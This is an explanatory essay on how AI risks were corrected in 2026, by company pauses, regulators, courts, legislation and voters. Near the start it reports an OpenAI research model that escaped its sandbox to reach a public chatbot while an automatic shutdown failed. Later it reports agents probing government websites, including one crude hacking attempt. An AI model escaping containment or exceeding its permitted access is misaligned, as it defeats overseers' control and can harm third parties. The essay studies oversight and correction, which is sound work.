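Companies sometimes correct themselves without waiting for an outsider's report. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, with access to the live internet blocked. It found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help.

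TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

The quick alert is also indirect evidence about METR's findings, because it suggests that the wider monitoring OpenAI had announced in August was in place, at least for some training. Two months before the alert, OpenAI had not monitored reinforcement learning, but in September its monitor caught a problem in what appears to have been a reinforcement learning run.

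OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. Its account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. But according to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company first stopped the affected run and later decided to stop the others. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this decision came hours after the company disclosed other incidents on 25 September. The full pause may therefore have lasted about six days rather than eleven.

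The dates help show who caused the correction. If OpenAI stopped everything on 20 September, its own monitoring is enough to explain the decision, but if it waited until after the disclosures, public pressure may have contributed. Legislators and technical experts were already urging AI companies to slow down. Transluce, an outside evaluator, had also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that the attempt had affected its systems.

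OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having people attack the system to look for others. It also decided to abandon the model involved and train a new one from scratch, which costs more than repairing the network. It now says that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would shorten only the last part of September's delay, because somebody or something still has to give the order.

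The incident also exposed a weakness in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the escape, argues that such documentation should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. The written argument didn't prevent the mistake, but it made clear which assumption had failed, so the company knew what else to stop. An outside evaluator could have challenged that assumption beforehand.

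This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The company expects to pause again. More pauses would be reasonable if each leads to repairs, but they could also mean that the company keeps finding faults only after an agent has exploited them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

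The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The rest of society would therefore gain only about 5% to 7% of the delay as extra time to prepare. That seems plausible, because research on better methods continues during the delay and other companies don't have to wait.

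Anthropic's engineers still get the full six weeks. If they use the time to fix a security flaw that would have let someone steal the model, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. The figure of two to three days is a stronger argument against relying on one company to slow the field. A joint delay would postpone more, but companies that discuss one have to consider competition law, and subscribers have already sued over the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down.

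In Arrow and Fisher's terms, the delay has option value only if Anthropic might change its plans because of what it learns. If the company would start training in January whatever it found, the delay would give it time for repairs but no option value. Publishing the conditions for starting, as OpenAI did for its restart, would help outsiders tell whether the findings could change Anthropic's plans.

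### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its October filing sets out who could reverse a decision like this one, an arrangement Fortune describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board of directors. Its trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they don't profit directly when the share price rises. On almost every other question put to shareholders, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, hold that share through a joint company.

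Suppose investors wanted to cancel the training delay because it was costing them money. Even if every shareholder except the founders voted to cancel it, they would have only 49.9% of the vote and would lose. This is an advantage for safety because it protects a cautious decision from investor pressure.

Suppose the founders wanted to train a dangerous model and an employee objected. Shareholders still couldn't stop the founders. The board could, since a board can normally replace a chief executive, and the trust could choose directors willing to do so. The employee would therefore need to convince the directors chosen by the trust, or the trustees themselves. This voting structure doesn't give the employee a right to a hearing.

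The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their joint vote. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards such an amendment, the main check on them would depend partly on their own consent. The filing describes the trustees' powers, but only a serious disagreement would show whether they are willing to use them.

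### Laws that protect AI whistleblowers

An employee whose company ignores an objection can raise it outside the company, but ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and training a dangerous model may be legal. California, the European Union and members of the US Congress have each tried to fill part of this gap.

| Law | What a protected report can be about | Who can receive it |
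|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress in May 2025 | AI-related offences, security weaknesses, and serious dangers to the public | The employer, federal authorities, and Congress |

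California's law forbids developers of the largest models from punishing employees for protected reports or banning such reports by contract. The biggest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

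The law also limits protection to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic danger as, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. An expert tester who thought GPT-4o had become harmfully flattering would probably have had no protection.

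The EU directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and allows them to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the directive protects people who report broken rules, so it helps less with dangers that the rules don't cover.

The American proposal, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties, would cover reports of serious dangers even where no law has been broken. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double the lost pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

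None of these laws clearly protects an employee who gives confidential information to METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company, even when the company has invited it in. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that this omission matters. Legislators could fix it by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who can receive a protected report and requiring those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. None of the laws offers a financial reward either, although rewards seem to have done more than legal protection to expose fraud.

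There is little record of how well any of this works. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, but only from 2027. The EU's protection for reports about the AI Act is four months old, too recent for a disputed dismissal to have gone through the courts. By Tran's standard, these are mandates whose use is still unknown.

### Objections that never become cases

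In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign contracts promising never to criticise the company or mention the promise, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no objections or because speaking could cost them their shares. OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week of the report.

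Suppressed objections distort any estimate of how often companies listen. For example, if employees raised 100 serious objections and their companies acted on 30, the public might hear about 15 of those 30 but only 7 of the 70 that the companies rejected. Companies would then appear to have acted on 68% of objections (15 of 22), when the true rate was 30%.

The distortion can also make companies look less responsive than they are. A company that fixes a fault quietly may never tell anyone, while a dismissed employee has good reason to publish a letter. If the public hears about 3 of the 30 successes and 35 of the 70 failures, companies will appear to listen only 8% of the time. The gap that OpenAI's staff found in its monitoring would have been one of these quiet corrections if METR's researchers hadn't been in the building. Collecting more news reports wouldn't remove the distortion, because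 they would be selected in the same uneven way.

Nearly all of these cases also come from two companies, partly because both let evaluators in or published accounts of their own incidents. A company that admits no evaluators and reports no incidents will produce fewer embarrassing stories, whatever its agents are doing. Even OpenAI disclosed some incidents late. TechSpot reports that one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics website in June 2026, and that the authorities, who had the best reason to object, didn't learn of it until September.

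## Cases of correction by regulators, courts and voters

In almost all of the cases involving employees and evaluators, the company decided whether to act on the objection. A government can order a correction that a company wouldn't choose, if officials learn of the mistake in time and the law lets them act. Both conditions were met in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

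### Waymo's freeway permit

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The restriction also covers the company's permit for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

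The DMV could act quickly partly because it already knew about the problem. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and issued a recall over how its cars detected construction zones. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, and it resumed the rides later that year. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the DMV's view that the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. The DMV therefore replaced those measures with a stricter one.

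Waymo needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, which puts the burden of proof on the company. It has to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the freeways. The California DMV has set no timetable. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. By the end of November it had issued two more safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

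The restriction may still have been a mistake. Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101, and that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If they are that safe on freeways, some passengers are now taking more dangerous rides in ordinary cars. But the 82% figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles and doesn't measure how its cars behave around road workers. The DMV can lift the restriction once Waymo has better evidence, which makes it easier to justify acting before the evidence is complete.

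This arrangement would earn the top grade in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, because an outside authority had the legal power to halt a system and used it. It helped that the mistakes happened on a public road, in front of police officers and people with cameras.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

Mistakes by AI agents are much harder to see. On 17 June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website, apparently to answer a question about school counsellors, and made one crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack it. The department heard about this 100 days later, on 25 September, from outside researchers who had found traces of the requests in public web archives (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests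 that the agents were OpenAI's.

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the access happened in the summer and, according to the agencies, exposed no private data.

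Accounts differ on who first noticed the intrusions. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) credits researchers at Transluce and says OpenAI missed them. But in the Associated Press report *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026), OpenAI says it discovered the access during its own continuing review. Transluce told the reporters that it had given OpenAI new details about activity that was already partly known. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have found the SEC and Census access while Transluce found the attempt on the Education Department.

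No government agency noticed first in any of these accounts. That is understandable, because most of the activity was reading public pages, and busy websites get a lot of automated traffic. Australia still had reason to complain. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August that its agent had intruded into a government health website, told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents it published.

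Even an agency that had noticed would have had fewer options than the DMV. It could have blocked the traffic, complained to OpenAI or asked prosecutors whether the agents had broken the law. But OpenAI didn't need a permit to run its agents, so the agency had no permit to restrict. OpenAI itself decided to pause training. The American incidents seem to have done little damage, and a response as drastic as Waymo's suspension might have been excessive. Requiring OpenAI to tell the affected agency within a few days would have been a small burden and would have let someone outside the company judge how serious the incident was.

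### The commitment signed at the White House

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan under which companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside auditors would evaluate the controls, and an independent board-level committee would review the reports.

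CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that the standards are voluntary, and the White House announced no way of enforcing them. According to Görgen, no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the committee would be each company's own board. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "consequences" for breaking the agreement but didn't say what they would be.

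The audits could still be useful, because shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings, so a critical report would give a board a reason to act. But many past failures happened after someone inside the company had given a warning. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An auditor might have presented those concerns to the board in a form that was harder to dismiss, but the company would still have decided whether to act on them.

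Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which is the most obvious agency to enforce a public pledge because it can act against companies that deceive consumers with false promises.

Zuckerberg called the commitment a start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been meeting since July to set up a private standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would define how companies should report incidents. A common format would make companies easier to compare, but the same companies would decide what counts as an incident.

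### What frontier AI laws let authorities do

Laws in California, New York and the European Union give public authorities a role. The table summarises what each allows but omits the rules on labelling and whistleblowing.

| Law | What authorities can demand | Power to stop or recall a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, reports on new models, and notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | None, but fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
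| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plans, and notice of incidents within 72 hours | None, but fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Documents, and access to a model in order to evaluate it | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission has had these powers since August 2026 |

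Only the EU's law resembles the DMV's authority over Waymo. A company that disobeys the Commission faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the EU's rule on marking AI content. But the Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market, and most of the duties apply once a company puts its model on that market. They might not cover a model that an American company uses only internally, or the next research model that escapes its restrictions.

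California's law reaches further into companies by requiring the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of models. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly. A company that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. An incident in which agents read public data on an SEC website would probably not qualify.

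The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped that ban when they agreed on the final text. This removed a way to stop a dangerous release, but it also spared companies from having to guess what a court would later call unreasonable. The final law resembles California's closely enough that companies can comply with both.

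The state laws may not last. Congress has tried to override state AI rules, and the Trump administration has tried to do the same by attaching conditions to federal infrastructure money. Trump opposes federal legislation, so overriding the state laws without replacing them would leave the White House commitment as the main national rule for frontier companies.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

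Governments can also need correcting. In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage.

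Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures later that month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation. Both rulings decided only what would happen while the cases continued.

On one reading, a company acted as a check on a government. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could remove the need for soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal or abusive order. A supplier that won't let its model do certain work restores a little of the protection their refusal would provide. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* supports this reading and calls the department's response retaliation.

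The department's supporters see the dispute as an elected government checking a company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and officials said they had no plans to do the two things it wanted to rule out. In their view, Congress and the courts should set limits on the armed forces, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. They also argue that a company that can refuse surveillance could later refuse a legitimate defensive operation.

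The second reading is a good argument for letting the department buy from someone else, but not for punishing Anthropic. If suppliers expect punishment for refusing, the government will hear fewer objections, including ones it would have wanted to hear. The first reading has a weakness too, because one company's refusal has limited effect when others are willing to sell. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, although it said its terms also protected against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Having several suppliers prevents one company from vetoing a government's plans, but it also makes it easier for the government to get around a justified refusal.

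Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a "warning shot". Their definition of extreme concentration requires power that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The dispute fell well short of that, since Anthropic could go to court and the department could find another supplier. It would have been closer if the courts had refused to hear the case or if only one company had been able to build such models.

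### Laws for an unwilling agency

Legislators write most laws on the assumption that the agency in charge will want to enforce them. An article in Asterisk argues that AI laws should work even if the agency does not. President Biden's executive order on AI depended on the support of whoever was president, and Trump rescinded it in the first week of his second term.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee take a complaint to federal court if the Department of Labor hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, so officials couldn't block a case by delaying it indefinitely. A hostile department could still hastily reject the complaint just before the deadline, but it would have to put its reasons on record.

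Having a court as a backup to an agency can make correction much more likely. Suppose an agency acts on 40% of well-founded complaints, and a court would act on half of those the agency ignores. The chance of a decision then rises from 0.4 to 0.7. In the earlier worked example, where a government considers handing a public service to an AI system, this raises the value of a reversible arrangement from 7.3 to 16.5, which makes it better than an irreversible commitment worth 10. The calculation assumes that the court decides in time. A six-month wait may be tolerable for an employee who wants a job back, but it could be too long for a dangerous model, which could do its damage in a week.

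Asterisk also proposes giving Congress its own technical experts, so that legislators don't have to rely on lobbyists or the executive branch. Congress had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until it defunded it in 1995, and members of both parties have proposed reviving it. A more ambitious plan would fund technical help for state attorneys general, who enforce many AI rules but mostly lack staff able to evaluate the products.

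The network providing that help would be based at the FTC, with legal protection from interference. This arrangement may be the weakest part of the plan, because Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025. An independent university or a group of states might be a safer host. Asterisk expects Republicans to resist the idea, since many of them think it would lead to more lawsuits against companies.

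Letting courts, states and Congress all intervene also slows down good policies. A future administration that wants to respond quickly to a dangerous model will face more obstacles. Asterisk accepts this drawback on the grounds that nobody yet knows which AI rules should be national. The argument is most convincing for routes that let people report a danger or get a hearing. It is less convincing for emergency powers to halt a model, because interventions by several bodies could delay a correction until it is too late to help.

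### An antitrust suit over slowing down

Courts can also obstruct a correction. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

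American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but each company may decide on its own to slow down. The plaintiffs therefore need to show an agreement. They rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

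The companies' public support for an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a secret contract. But if the court finds an agreement, the companies may not be able to defend it by arguing that slower development is safer. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding because it thought competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court said the association should take that argument to Congress.

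The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-making companies would make AI more dangerous.

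Voters and courts can challenge a pause ordered by a legislature, whereas companies could write a private agreement that hurts smaller rivals or ends as soon as it becomes expensive. But a pause by one company achieves little when rivals keep going, as the estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay suggests, and Congress has passed no law to coordinate pauses. Even a weak lawsuit could make companies' lawyers nervous about discussing when to stop.

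Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the US government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered a question about a formal exemption from antitrust law opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety discussions between companies are legal, such as sharing details of a new attack, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

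### What local voters can decide

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too quick, as did 54% of Republicans. The interviews took place from 24 to 28 September, just as OpenAI disclosed its agents' use of government websites, which may have made people more worried than usual.

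Voters have trouble acting on that view through national parties. In the same survey, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Nobody could vote directly on how fast companies train new models, but people in some towns could vote on the data centres that house the computers.

On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and took the restrictive side in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the results by type:

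| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved other binding limits | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected measures that would have helped data centres | 6 |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 |

Nine of the 40 therefore had no legal force. The lopsided result is also weak evidence of national opinion, because towns probably hold these votes where opposition is already strong. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll that is more informative about Ohio, which had 21 of the measures. The poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

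A local vote can block a data centre in a town, delay it or make it more expensive, but it can't make a company test a model, withdraw one or train it more slowly. The developer can often build somewhere else. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres operating. If enough places refused new ones, a shortage of computing power could slow AI down, but it would slow medical research and chatbots along with the riskiest training runs.

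Most voters weren't trying to correct AI safety mistakes. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land. The measures are a fairly direct way to correct these problems, and some keep later choices open. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for large developments, including any that use more than 20 megawatts of electricity. Residents can still approve a proposal that addresses their objections. A full ban would prevent that until voters or officials repealed it.

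Local votes may also influence people with wider powers. Sherrod Brown made data centres a central issue in his successful campaign for a US Senate seat in Ohio. But he and the other new senators could vote for laws about electricity prices without addressing how companies test their models.

### Talks between the United States and China

Even a national law would leave other countries' developers free to continue. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December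 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI under human control.

The most specific promise was that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to this, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts.

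Without a written text, the two governments can disagree about what "involved" means. One might require an officer to approve each strike, while the other might only require an officer to switch the system on. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone how much of the decision to strike is made by its software.

The incident channel could be useful sooner, because it doesn't require either side to give up a weapon. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it. American officials could tell them only if the company had noticed the break-in and reported it.
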